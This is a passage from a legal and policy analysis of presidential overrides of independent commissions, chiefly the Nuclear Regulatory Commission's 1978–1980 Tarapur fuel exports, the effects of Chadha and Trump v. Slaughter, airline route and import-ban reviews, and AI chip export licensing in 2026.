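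On that view, Carter could have sent the fuel in 1980 even if the Senate had voted against him, but he did not act as though this were a realistic option. He lobbied senators from his plane, and the State Department told its embassy that a Senate vote for disapproval would complete the process. Defying both houses a few weeks before an election would have hurt him badly politically, whatever his lawyers thought of the resolution.

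### What remains of Section 126

The sixty-day wait is probably still valid. In *Chadha*, the Supreme Court wrote approvingly of laws that require the executive branch to report a decision and then wait before carrying it out. Congress can use the time to hold hearings, pressure the President or pass a law against the export. If it passes only a concurrent resolution, the President can legally ignore it.

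A court would also have to decide whether the President's override power survives without the veto. Justice William Rehnquist argued in his *Chadha* dissent that Congress would not have let the executive branch suspend deportations without keeping a veto, so if the veto was invalid, the power to suspend was too. An opponent of a nuclear export could make the same argument about Section 126. If it succeeded, the President could no longer override the Commission, and a refusal would be final unless Congress passed a law.

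Courts usually remove the invalid part of a law and keep the rest. The Supreme Court did so in *Chadha* and again in *Alaska Airlines v. Brock*, and the Congressional Research Service found that lower courts have generally done the same. The President would therefore most likely keep the override and Congress would lose the veto, although Congress may have been willing to accept the override only because it could block one. That result would reverse the balance Congress chose in 1978.

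Congress has fixed similar provisions elsewhere, amending several laws to replace concurrent resolutions with joint resolutions, which the President can veto, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' guide to procedure. In 1985, it made this change to section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, which covers nuclear cooperation agreements and had originally let Congress reject them by concurrent resolution.

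Congress did not make the same change to the override clause. Section 126 mentions joint resolutions in two other places, for the yearly exemptions that covered the European Atomic Energy Community and for new export criteria. Congress did not add these mentions later to fix the section, which has had only two minor amendments. Another leftover provision, listed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Statutory Legislative Procedures*, is in a different law and still allows Congress to authorise spending on foreign spent fuel by concurrent resolution.

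Legislative veto clauses can still have some political effect. By one count, Congress enacted almost 1,000 more of them between *Chadha* and the end of 2013, and agencies sometimes comply because they depend on Congress for money. That dependence gives Congress less influence over an override, which is a single decision by a President who has already rejected the Commission's finding.

A joint resolution is a much weaker substitute because the President who signed the order can veto it, and Congress then needs two-thirds of the votes in each house to override him. Emergency powers raise the same problem. Legal Planet's *Bring Back the Legislative Veto* (2026) explains that Congress could originally end a President's use of economic emergency powers by a concurrent resolution that senators could not filibuster. Senators can hold up an ordinary joint resolution unless sixty of them vote to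 end debate.

Congress would also have little time. Some laws extend the waiting period automatically if Congress passes a joint resolution, and again if the President vetoes it, but Section 126 does not. In 1980 Congress took 97 calendar days to hold its first votes. A President could spend most of the remaining time considering the resolution, then veto it and perhaps send the fuel before Congress had voted on overriding the veto.

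### The 1980 votes under other rules

The outcome depended as much on the rule Congress chose as on how many members opposed the export. The table applies four other rules to the September 1980 votes, assuming that no member would have changed their vote.

| Rule | House | Senate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both houses must disapprove by concurrent resolution (the rule in 1980) | Disapproves, 298–98 | Does not disapprove, 46–48 | Fuel goes |
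| Both houses must disapprove by joint resolution, which the President can veto | Disapproves, 298–98 | Does not disapprove, 46–48 | Fuel goes |
| Both houses must override a veto by two-thirds | 264 votes needed, 298 available | 63 votes needed, 46 available | Fuel goes |
| Either house can disapprove | Disapproves, 298–98 | No vote needed | Fuel blocked |
| Both houses must approve | Refuses, 298–98 | Approves, 48–46 | Fuel blocked |

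A joint resolution would have failed in the Senate, so Carter would not have had to veto it. If it had passed and he had vetoed it, the House would have had 34 more votes than it needed to override the veto, but the Senate would have been 17 short. Carter would have needed the support of 32 of the 94 voting senators to protect his order from an override, compared with the 47 he needed under the actual rule. The AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill on exports of AI chips, would rely on a joint resolution.

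If both houses had needed to approve the export, the House vote alone would have blocked it. This rule would still be constitutional if Congress gave its approval in a joint resolution that the President could sign. Delay would also help the export's opponents, since the President could not send the fuel without a vote.

The assumption that nobody would have changed their vote is a large one. House members may have found it easier to oppose Carter because they expected the Senate to have the final say. Under an approval rule, Carter would have had to concentrate on the House from the start, and he might have followed Bingham's advice and asked for only one shipment. Under a joint resolution, some senators might have voted against the fuel because they knew Carter could veto the resolution.

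But Carter would have had to win over 101 more members to get the fuel through the House. He had 98 of the 396 votes cast and needed 199 for a majority. Even if changing the rule, or asking for only one shipment, had won over a third of his opponents, he would still have fallen just short. The 1978 shipment would have had a better chance, because the House had backed Carter on it by a margin of 46 votes.

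## What made the Commission independent

Congress voted on the Tarapur fuel in 1980 only because five commissioners had refused to license it. They refused even though the State Department had already announced that Carter was prepared to send the fuel, and none of them lost their job over it. A President today could probably dismiss commissioners who refused an export, and might then not need to override them.

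People may call an agency independent because the President cannot dismiss its members for disagreeing with him, because they reach their own findings without taking instructions, or because nobody else in the executive branch can authorise what it has refused. In 1980 the commissioners had secure tenure and took no instructions on their findings, but Section 126 let the President authorise exports they had refused, subject to Congress.

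The Commission had the final say on exports until 1978. According to GAO's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981), it could deny an export even when there were overriding foreign policy reasons to allow it. Concern about this was one of Congress's motives for creating the presidential override. The Act therefore weakened the Commission, even though it gave the commissioners clearer criteria to apply and Carter's opponents defended it in 1980 as a limit on the President.

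### Terms, party limits and removal

The President nominates the five commissioners and the Senate confirms them. They serve staggered five-year terms, one of which ends every 30 June, as Morgan Lewis' *With a New Chair and Full Commission, NRC Enters 2026* (2026) explains. Unless someone leaves early, a new President has to wait about two and a half years to fill three of the five seats. No more than three commissioners may belong to the same party. The law lets the President remove a commissioner for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and until recently lawyers took this to rule out removal for any other reason, such as refusing to license an export.

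The President can change the chair at any time. Carter replaced Hendrie as chairman after the Three Mile Island accident, but Hendrie stayed on as a commissioner. In May 1980 he voted with the others to refuse the fuel export.

Fixed terms gave less protection to commissioners who wanted a second term, since the President decided whether to renominate them. But Carter reappointed Gilinsky in 1979, after Gilinsky had voted against both Tarapur exports considered under the new law. Custom also protected commissioners. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in 2026 that the laws creating the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Election Commission do not restrict dismissals, yet both agencies had generally remained independent.

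### Proposals to move export licensing elsewhere

After Three Mile Island, critics argued that export work was distracting the Commission from reactor safety. The presidential commission on the accident recommended in October 1979 that the NRC give up duties unrelated to safety. In January 1980 a second inquiry proposed moving export licensing to the State Department or the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Neither report analysed whether these changes would make American reactors safer.

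In February 1980 the Commission's chairman, speaking for three of the five members, asked the White House budget director to include the transfer of export licensing in Carter's plan to reorganise the agency. The majority said exports took up too much of their time and the Commission's expertise in the subject was narrow. The other two sharply disagreed. They thought the Commission had always had enough time for safety but had been too relaxed about it. GAO did not name them, but they were probably Gilinsky and Bradford.

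Carter left export licensing with the NRC. The agency's *Task V.B*, a record of its follow-up to the accident, notes that no law transferring the responsibility passed. Three of the commissioners who refused the Tarapur fuel export in May had asked three months earlier to be relieved of export licensing.

GAO found little evidence that exports were a distraction. The office that handled most licences had 12 professionals and three support staff, in an agency with about 3,300 positions, and it did no reactor safety work. The commissioners personally reviewed 60% of major exports in the first year of the 1978 Act but 36% in the third. These figures probably understate the burden on them, because they measure applications rather than hours, and a case like Tarapur could occupy the commissioners for months.

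Critics also said that the Commission interfered in foreign policy and knew too little about nuclear weapons to judge national security. Its membership changed unpredictably, while fuel contracts lasted for decades. If anyone had to oversee the President, the critics thought it should be Congress. They added that removing the Commission would be the most visible way to reassure foreign customers.

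GAO answered that an independent reviewer made officials less likely to sacrifice long-term non-proliferation aims for short-term political reasons. It also thought staggered terms would let policy change gradually instead of abruptly with each administration. The Tarapur cases give both sides some support. Ahearne's arrival turned a tie into an approval within a year, the kind of unpredictability the critics meant. But in 1980 the Commission applied the safeguards deadline even though State had strong diplomatic reasons to avoid it.

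Warren Donnelly of the Congressional Research Service set out three alternatives for Congress in February 1980: a small new independent export agency, an autonomous unit inside another regulator, or a transfer to an executive department. GAO added a fourth, in which an executive agency would license all exports and Congress would review only the large or sensitive ones, as it did with major arms sales. The arms law let Congress block a sale by concurrent resolution, so this check would have lasted only until *Chadha* in 1983.

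GAO said that whether to remove the Commission from export licensing was a judgment call, and it did not find the case for removal strong enough to recommend it. It suggested letting an exporter demand that an application go to the President once the Commission had held it for 120 days after the State Department's approval. Congress did not adopt this either.

Congress had never required independent review very consistently. The Energy Department authorised exports of nuclear technology, such as licences to manufacture American reactors abroad, and only had to consult the Commission.

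### The 2025 orders and Hanson's dismissal

The White House directly challenged the commissioners' independence in 2025. In February President Trump signed Executive Order 14215, which extended White House review of new regulations to many independent agencies. It also made the legal interpretations of the President and the Attorney General binding on everyone in the executive branch.

Under that rule, the Attorney General could have told the commissioners in 1980 to adopt State's reading of the grace period. This might have won back the votes of Hendrie and Kennedy, who had been willing to license fuel during the grace period, and left the decision to Ahearne. But an Attorney General's opinion could not have settled the factual question that troubled Ahearne, which was whether Indira Gandhi's government would keep India's promises.

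In May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the Commission to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*. Congress had split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely to separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion.

Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, the following month. Hanson, whose term ran until June 2029, said that Trump had given no cause. Another commissioner, Annie Caputo, resigned at the end of July, which left three members, the minimum for a quorum. More than 500 of the agency's roughly 2,800 staff, including the general counsel, also left during the year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*.

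The Senate confirmed Ho Nieh to Hanson's seat and Douglas Weaver to Caputo's before the end of the year. In January 2026 Trump made Nieh chairman of a Commission on which Republicans now had a 3–2 majority (E&E News' *Trump replaces NRC chair as he remakes agency*). Democrats had held three of the five seats before the dismissal, and if Hanson had stayed they would normally have kept them until June 2027, when Bradley Crowell's term ends. The dismissal therefore helped give Trump a Republican majority in December 2025, about eighteen months early, without breaking the limit on party membership.

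David Wright, Nieh's predecessor as chairman, told a conference in late 2025 that "the old NRC is gone", Nuclear Engineering International reported. By September 2026 the executive order had led to 27 rulemakings. Nieh was asked in a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) whether the agency had properly assessed their combined effect on safety and independent oversight. In November the Commission limited its outside safety experts' reviews to novel and safety-significant issues, partly to meet the order's deadlines. The experts' chairman supported the change, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

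Nieh was still defending the agency's autonomy at an energy conference in June, where he also said that growing demand for power required faster licensing (Acharya 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). There appear to have been no further dismissals, and Trump gave Weaver a full term to June 2031. The Commission has clearly followed the President's lead on reactor policy, but that is weak evidence of whether it would refuse an export he wanted, and no such case has come to light.

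### *Trump v. Slaughter*

When Trump dismissed Hanson, the main precedent against the dismissal was *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. In that 1935 case, the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the President remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. The Court had already signalled in 2025 that it might not uphold the precedent, by letting Trump's dismissal of a labour board member stand while her lawsuit continued.

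The Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, in March 2025 because her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He did not accuse her of any of the failings that the law lists as grounds for removal.

Chief Justice John Roberts started from the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to a single President. The President needs subordinates to carry out the laws, and Roberts argued that the President can answer for their actions only if he can dismiss them. Roberts cited the First Congress, which accepted in 1789 that the President could remove department heads, and a 1926 decision on the dismissal of a postmaster.

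The 1935 Court had made an exception for the FTC because it thought the agency exercised no executive power. Roberts replied that the FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in federal court, all of which he considered executive. Slaughter argued that Congress had relied on *Humphrey's* for decades when it created new agencies. Roberts answered that shielding agencies from presidential control was the problem, not a reason to keep the precedent. When the three dissenting justices pointed to the long history of such agencies, he cited *Chadha*, in which the Court struck down the legislative veto even though nearly 300 existed.

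*Chadha* in effect ended Congress's power to block a presidential override by concurrent resolution. *Slaughter* probably removes another check, the tenure protection of the commissioners whose refusal would make an override necessary. In both cases the Court struck down the limit on the executive branch and left the rest of the law in force.

*Slaughter* directly decided only the FTC's case. But like the FTC, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes binding rules, decides cases and penalises companies, and its removal clause uses the same words. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concluded that the President can now probably remove members of dozens of similar agencies at will. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who wrote the dissent, listed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among those likely to become "purely executive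 agencies".

Sotomayor argued that the Constitution contains no provision for dismissing officials except by impeachment, and that Congress and Presidents of both parties had accepted independent commissions for 140 years. She quoted the Court's 1935 warning that an official who can be dismissed at will "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence". She also thought the other protections would be much weaker, because a President could get around a party limit by dismissing the other party's members, and could cut a fixed term short.

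The Commission's independence in export licensing might have been hard to protect even if Sotomayor's view had prevailed. She accepted that the Court could step in if Congress prevented a President from carrying out his constitutional role in areas such as war or foreign affairs. The override would have been the Commission's best defence, because a President who could overrule the commissioners could still conduct foreign policy.

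The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the central bank. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided 5–4 the same day, it upheld the law that protects the bank's governors from dismissal without cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Trump had tried to dismiss one governor, Lisa Cook, over allegations of mortgage fraud. The Court based the exception on history, since the First and Second Banks of the United States influenced monetary policy in the country's early decades without being fully under the President's control. The Court did not fully define "cause", so a President could try again on other grounds, as Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* points out.

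The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has no comparable predecessor. Its work began with the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, so it would need a different argument to claim the same protection.

### Getting a licence without an override

A President who can dismiss commissioners has another way to get an export approved. He can remove, or threaten to remove, those who refuse until a majority is willing to make the findings. The Commission then issues an ordinary licence, and the case never reaches him under Section 126.

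| | Override after a refusal | Licence after dismissals |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's reasons | It must publish its refusal, its reasons and any dissents | There is no refusal to publish |
| President's reasons | He must make the determination in Section 126 and explain the export to Congress | He need not give any |
| Congress | Has sixty days of continuous session to review the order | Does not review the export, though the Senate must confirm any new commissioners |
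| Export criteria | Do not bind the President, on the Justice Department's reading | The Commission must still find that the export meets them |

If Carter had been free to dismiss commissioners, he could have broken the April 1978 tie by removing either Gilinsky or Bradford. Three commissioners make a quorum, so the remaining three could have approved the fuel by 2–1, and the House would have had no order to vote on that July.

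Dismissals alone would not have worked in 1980, because all five commissioners had refused to approve the export. Replacing three of them would have given Carter a majority, but only after the Senate confirmed their successors. Threatening dismissal might have been quicker, because Hendrie and Kennedy already thought India should have the fuel, and there was a reading of the law that would have let them approve it.

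Pressure of this kind would be hard to detect, because outsiders would see only a licence and could not easily tell whether the commissioners had changed their minds about the law or were worried about their jobs. Commissioners who still disagreed could publish a dissent, as Gilinsky and Bradford did in 1979, but they would risk dismissal.

### What still restrains a President

Dismissing commissioners does not repeal the export criteria. To approve an export, a compliant Commission would have to find that the country met the full-scope safeguards requirement, even if everyone knew it did not. Opponents could challenge that finding in court, whereas a presidential override would give them no finding to challenge. The requirement is clear enough that such a challenge could matter. The criteria that depend on trusting a government's promises would restrain the Commission much less, because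 judges have been reluctant to second-guess nuclear export decisions and opponents have struggled to show that they have standing.

The Senate can refuse to confirm new commissioners. If fewer than three commissioners remain, the Commission cannot decide a case, and the President has to wait at least 120 days and then issue an order that Congress can review. But three commissioners from his own party are enough for a quorum, so he could dismiss the others and leave their seats empty. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require more than a simple majority for decisions, so that at least one member of the minority party would have to agree. That would help only if the required majority were based on all five seats, including empty ones. The President could also veto the bill.

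Dismissing a commissioner over an export could still hurt the president politically, particularly if the commissioner explained why in public. Hanson's case suggests the damage may be modest, since the Senate filled his seat within six months. But his dismissal had no apparent connection with exports, and removing someone for refusing to send uranium to a country without full-scope safeguards would probably cause more trouble.

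A President might still prefer the override for a single disputed export. Since *Chadha*, he has had to do little more than sign an order, explain it and wait. That is probably easier than removing several members of an agency that also regulates every American power reactor. Removing them would make more sense if he expected the Commission to keep refusing exports.

The override also gives commissioners some protection. Hendrie and Kennedy could refuse the licence in 1980 without keeping the fuel from India, because Carter could still authorise the export. If the Commission had kept the final say, a President who badly wanted an export would now have a much stronger reason to dismiss the commissioners blocking it.

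## Other commissions whose decisions a President can overrule

Carter's two orders, both for the same power station, are weak evidence of how Presidents normally use such a power. Two other commissions have much longer records. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines until the end of 1984, needed the President's approval to award international routes. The International Trade Commission can ban imports that infringe American patents, and the President has sixty days to cancel the ban. Presidents changed route awards repeatedly but have cancelled very few import bans.

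### How the Board awarded routes

An American airline that wanted to fly abroad applied to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which sent the President a copy of the application before holding a hearing. Several airlines often competed for one route. The Board decided whether the public needed the service and which airline should provide it, then sent its decision to the White House before publishing it. The President could approve the award, reject it or tell the Board to change it. Until 1978 the law set no test or deadline for his decision on a route award and did not require him to give reasons.

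The Supreme Court also declined to intervene in *Chicago & Southern Air Lines, Inc. v. Waterman Steamship Corp* (1948). Waterman had lost a Caribbean route to a rival and argued that the Board lacked evidence that the winner was fit to fly it and had refused to reopen the case when circumstances changed. The President had altered other parts of the Board's decision, citing only "certain factors relating to our broad national welfare" and his special responsibilities.

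Justice Robert Jackson, writing for a 5–4 majority, held that no court could hear Waterman's complaint at any stage. Before the President acted, the Board's decision was only a recommendation, so courts had no final order to review. Once he approved it, the whole order rested on his discretion in foreign affairs and defence. Jackson thought judges should not second-guess decisions that might depend on secret intelligence.

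Justice William Douglas argued in dissent that a court could review the Board's work without reviewing the President's. The President had changed nothing about Waterman's application, so the Board alone had decided it. Douglas warned that the ruling would protect the Board no matter how lawlessly it acted. He had the better argument on this point, because judging whether an airline was fit to fly did not require intelligence reports.

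Later courts relaxed the rule slightly and heard claims that the Board had exceeded its legal authority. But they would not review the merits of an award, even when the President wanted them to. In 1976 Gerald Ford approved American Airlines for the Chicago–Montreal route and wrote that no defence or foreign policy considerations lay behind his decision. Five losing airlines sued, and the government agreed that the court could hear the case. The D.C. Circuit refused to review the award in *Braniff Airways, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Board* (1978), because a President could not choose which orders courts would review.

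### How often Presidents changed the awards

There seems to be no reliable count of how often Presidents changed the Board's route decisions, but John Barnum, a former deputy secretary of transportation, wrote in 1978 that they had been doing so for thirty years. His *Presidents and International Aviation* defended the power but conceded that "the record is poor", since each change led to accusations of playing domestic politics.

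The worst dispute was over new routes across the Pacific. In December 1968 Lyndon Johnson settled a four-year contest by giving routes to six of 18 competing airlines. Some of the airlines had hired his former aides, according to Time's *Airlines*, and the awards led to charges of string-pulling. Richard Nixon withdrew Johnson's decision four days after taking office (Nixon 1969, *Letter to the Chairman, Civil Aeronautics Board*). That spring he rejected direct routes from California to Asia and ordered the Board to recommend a carrier for a South Pacific route that would bypass California. He cited foreign relations and national security in his letter on these decisions, which survives in a trade report in the CIA's files.

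By 1976 the Ford White House worried that Congress would restrict the President's power to overrule the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB). Schmults and Connor (1976) reported in a memo to Ford, *Guidelines and Procedures for Presidential Review of CAB Decisions*, that "foreign policy" had come to include competition, inflation and the financial health of airlines. Some companies lobbied White House staff privately, and some obtained leaked copies of the Board's decisions. The American Bar Association had studied the power and found no abuse, but still wanted to withdraw part of it. Ford decided not to define foreign policy and to intervene only on matters "of truly Presidential concern". He also ordered his staff not to discuss pending cases with the airlines.

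Carter intervened again in January 1978. The Board had chosen Pan American to fly between Dallas and London, and he substituted Braniff, partly because he wanted regional airlines to bring low fares to international routes. Britain then rejected Braniff's fares. The Board retaliated by suspending a British airline's right to fly to Houston, but Carter asked it to withdraw the sanction while the two governments negotiated. In March Britain accepted the low fares and a more liberal agreement on charter flights. Barnum argued that the United States could not have reached this settlement if the Board's decisions had been final. His argument is plausible for the sanction, but it does not explain why Carter needed to choose the airline.

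### The narrower power after 1978

Later that year Congress limited the President to a veto. He could disapprove an international award only for reasons of foreign relations or national defence, not on economic grounds or because he preferred another airline. He had sixty days to act and had to publish his reasons as far as security allowed. If he did nothing, the award took effect as the Board's own decision, and courts could review it.

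A year later the White House asked how much power the President still had over the Board's decisions. The Board had approved Pan American's merger with National Airlines but refused to transfer National's Miami–London route. In *Federal Aviation Act* (1979), the Department of Justice's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that Carter could not give Pan American the route, but could veto the whole merger decision and make clear that he would keep doing so until the Board included the route. The office, which advised Carter on Tarapur six months later, also thought he could cite foreign relations as a reason even when the decision involved choosing an airline.

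One possible reason of this kind was the State Department's fear that Britain would keep a replacement airline out of Heathrow, causing a dispute. The Department of Justice warned Carter that there might be no dispute if the Board chose one of the other American airlines that already used Heathrow. It said he should consider this weakness in the argument because he would have to publish his reasons. The duty to publish therefore had some value even before Carter made his decision.

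Some later reviews were uneventful. In 1983 Wright, a White House budget official, advised Ronald Reagan to let two of the Board's decisions stand as "routine, noncontroversial matters". Congress closed the Board at the end of 1984, and the Transportation Department took over its international work. The U.S. Code's *Presidential review of actions about foreign air transportation* keeps the 1978 limits, but the President now reviews decisions by the Secretary of Transportation, whom he can dismiss.

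### Import bans and the Apple–Samsung case

Until 1975, the trade commission only advised the President. In a 1960s case about hearing aids, it found unanimously that the imports infringed a patent but split evenly on whether they had injured an American industry. President Johnson could have broken the tie but chose not to, according to *IP Law Essentials*, a history by the law firm Fish & Richardson. The commission now issues its own orders, which become final unless the President disapproves them.

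A company starts a case by complaining that imports infringe its patent. If the trade commission agrees, it must consider how a ban would affect public health, competition and consumers before imposing one. The order then goes to the President, who can cancel it for "policy reasons", a phrase the law does not define. Importers can keep selling the product during the sixty-day review if they post a bond. George W. Bush handed the review to the US Trade Representative in 2005.

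The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) counts six presidential disapprovals, the latest in 2013. Bressers (2015), in *A presidential remedy under administrative control*, discusses five earlier ones, from 1978 to 1987, which is consistent with WIPO's count, although the International Business Times called the 2013 case the fifth. The USITC's *Number of Active Exclusion Orders* lists 141 orders in effect at the end of 2024. Six disapprovals and 141 surviving orders would give a disapproval rate of about 4%, but the true rate must be lower because the 141 do not include orders that have expired since 1975.

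The 2013 case began when Samsung complained that older iPhones and iPads infringed its patents. In June the trade commission found that Apple had infringed one of them and ordered a ban. The patent covered technology in a mobile phone standard, so a company could not easily design around it. Samsung had promised to license such patents on fair terms, and it said Apple had avoided paying. Commissioner Dean Pinkert dissented, arguing that a ban would be against the public interest.

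Michael Froman, the Trade Representative, disapproved the ban on 3 August, at the end of the review period. In a published letter he cited the effects on competition and American consumers, and his concern that owners of patents like this one could use import bans to demand excessive fees. He added that Samsung could still pursue its rights in court. Two months later he let a ban that Apple had won on some Samsung products take effect. Froman had a principled reason to treat the companies differently, since Apple's patents in that case were not part of a standard, but both decisions favoured Apple, the American company.

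Courts can review an import ban that the President lets stand, but they cannot review his decision to cancel one. Reagan disapproved a ban on imported Duracell batteries in 1985, and when Duracell appealed, the court held that there was no longer a final order to review. Justice Jackson had used similar reasoning in *Waterman*.

| | Air routes before 1978 | Air routes from 1978 | Import bans since 1975 | Nuclear exports under Section 126 |
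|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the review | The Board submits every international award | Same | The trade commission submits every ban | The Commission refers a case, or the President takes it over after a long delay |
| Test | None in the law | Foreign relations or defence | "Policy reasons" | Serious harm to non-proliferation aims, or danger to defence and security |
| Published reasons | Not required | Required, as far as security permits | Not required, but published in 2013 | Order and explanation go to Congress |
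| Courts | No review of the merits | Can review awards the President lets stand | Can review bans he lets stand | Untested, but probably deferential |
| Congress | No vote | No vote | No vote | Sixty days to object, but its veto is almost certainly invalid |
| Use | Repeatedly | No reliable count | Six times | Twice |

### What rare use can and cannot show

The low rate of overrides for import bans is weak evidence of presidential restraint, because the trade commission sends Presidents every ban, including many that no official in Washington would want to cancel. Under Section 126, the President normally sees only the exports that the Commission will not license. Overrides were also rare as a share of all export decisions, because the Commission referred so few cases, but Carter overrode it both times it referred Tarapur cases to him. Measuring restraint would require knowing how often a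 President disagreed with a commission and still let its decision stand.

A commission may also avoid decisions it expects the President to reverse. The Ford White House planned for something close to this. Schmults and Connor noted that if the Board knew about a foreign policy objection in advance, it could write its decision "to avoid that objection" or set out alternatives. This could be sensible coordination, but someone looking only at the record of reversals would see agreement between the Board and the President.

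An older case suggests that a President could also influence awards he had no power to change. Two days before leaving office in January 1961, Dwight Eisenhower rejected the Board's new Pacific routes. He also expressed the "hope" that it would reconsider additional service between the mainland and Hawaii, which no longer needed his approval because Hawaii had become a state. The Board put the Hawaii award on hold, according to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *W. Air Lines, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Bd* (1965). It had considered the two sets of routes together, so it may have had its own reasons for waiting.

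A commission can also withhold a decision from the President. A complaint in a Reagan Library file says that the Board approved one airline's takeover of another without submitting the decision. More than two years later, the Board submitted only the final transfer of the foreign routes, which the complaint said "effectively circumvents Presidential review". In this case, the lack of a veto at the time of the takeover was not evidence of restraint by the President or caution by the Board.

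Commissions do not always give way. The nuclear commissioners refused the Tarapur fuel in 1980 knowing that Carter was prepared to send it. The trade commission went ahead with its ban on Apple products in June 2013, although the Justice Department and the patent office had warned in January against bans based on patents of that kind. The nuclear commissioners had less room to compromise than the Board, because the 1978 Act required specific findings about safeguards. The Board could usually defend several choices of airline as in the public interest, so it could switch without contradicting a clear legal rule.

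The best evidence would come from commissions' internal papers. If staff or hearing judges kept recommending one result and commissioners switched after hearing from the White House, that would suggest the commissioners were trying to avoid being overruled. But the Board also overruled its judges for ordinary reasons, so a switch alone would not be enough. In the Chicago–Montreal case, its judge had recommended Trans World Airlines. A better test would be whether the Board departed from its judges' advice more often in international awards than in domestic ones, which did not need presidential approval.

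If fear of reversal had shaped the Board's choices, those choices should have changed after the 1978 change in the law, when the President could no longer pick the airline. But Congress was deregulating the airlines at the same time, so the two effects would be hard to separate. For the trade commission, one could check whether bans based on patents in technical standards became less common after 2013 while companies kept asking for them. Pinkert's dissent would also help, because it shows that the commissioners had argued about the public interest before Froman intervened. Commissioners have published more separate opinions since then, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2017), which should make later disagreements easier to trace.

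Even clear findings about airlines or patents might not apply to nuclear fuel. A President can reassign an air route, as Nixon did, and a company that loses an import ban can still sue for damages. But spent fuel stays in the recipient country for decades, and the United States may be unable to get it back. Presidents may also have left most import bans alone because they did not care much who won. If so, their restraint is weak evidence of what they would do if a commission blocked an export they considered important to national security.

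## Who decides on AI chip exports in 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses American exports of AI chips. No independent commission can refuse them, and the President can dismiss the officials in charge. If he wants a sale to go ahead, he can have the department change its policy and grant the licence, so he does not need an override.

In December 2025, Donald Trump approved sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip. Six months later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, an American AI company, withdraw two of its models. Congress had no vote on either decision. By December 2026, it was close to giving itself a say over chip exports to China, though not over models.

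### How Commerce licenses a chip

The chips are mostly graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD, which AI developers use by the thousand to train and run models. They count as dual-use goods because they have civilian and military uses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (the 2018 Act) gives the President authority over such exports. Under the U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls*, he "shall rely on" the Secretaries of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy, among others, to exercise that authority.

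The 2018 Act sets few conditions for a licence. Commerce must involve other agencies, decide quickly and tell an applicant why it has refused. It must also refuse an export that would significantly harm the American defence industry. This last requirement is the closest equivalent to the Section 127 criteria, but it concerns where goods are made, while the nuclear criteria concern how the recipient uses them.

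If the departments disagree about an application, they follow steps that Bill Clinton laid down in Executive Order 12981 in 1995:

1. Commerce sends the application to State, Defense and Energy, which have thirty days to recommend approval or denial.
2. If they disagree, a committee of officials from the four departments discusses it. The chair, whom Commerce appoints, usually makes the decision alone.
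3. A department that objects has five days to appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, which decides by majority vote.
4. The next appeal goes to a board of cabinet secretaries, which also votes.
5. A department that loses there can appeal to the President.

The order allows ninety days to settle an application or send it to the President. This looks a little like Section 126, which also sends unresolved disputes to the President, but under the order everyone who votes along the way works for him. A secretary who thinks a chip sale is dangerous has to decide whether to take the case to a President who may already have announced that he wants the sale.

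The steps are also easier to change than Section 126. In the 2018 Act, Congress only advised Commerce to follow the 1995 order, through a "sense of Congress" provision. A President could replace the order with a new one.

Commerce can also slow a decision that other departments want. The government suspects a company called Megaspeed of helping China obtain restricted chips. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department and others had agreed to put Megaspeed on a list of national security concerns, but that Commerce "has the pen". *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026) reported a growing belief within the administration that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was delaying action. Lutnick had agreed to testify publicly on 17 December.

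### What stays confidential

The 2018 Act keeps information from licence applications out of public view unless Commerce decides that releasing it is in the national interest. The chair or senior minority member of a responsible congressional committee can ask for it, but the committee may publish confidential material only if it decides that withholding it would be against the national interest.

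Outsiders therefore do not normally learn who applied, what Commerce approved or whether another department objected. In the Tarapur cases, anyone could read why Gilinsky and Bradford would not license the fuel, but a Defense Department official who opposes a chip sale publishes no opinion explaining why.

Companies may see more of the rulemaking than the public does. Senator Andy Kim said on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia's general counsel had testified to having direct access to shape Commerce's export rules before they were published. Kim said the lawyer had also shared drafts with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance.

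### The H200 decision

The United States has kept Nvidia's best chips from China since 2022, so Nvidia designed a weaker one, the H20, to fall just below the limits. The Trump administration banned H20 sales in April 2025 and lifted the ban a few months later. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. On 8 December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is far more powerful than the H20. The administration also allowed sales of a comparable AMD chip, the MI325X.

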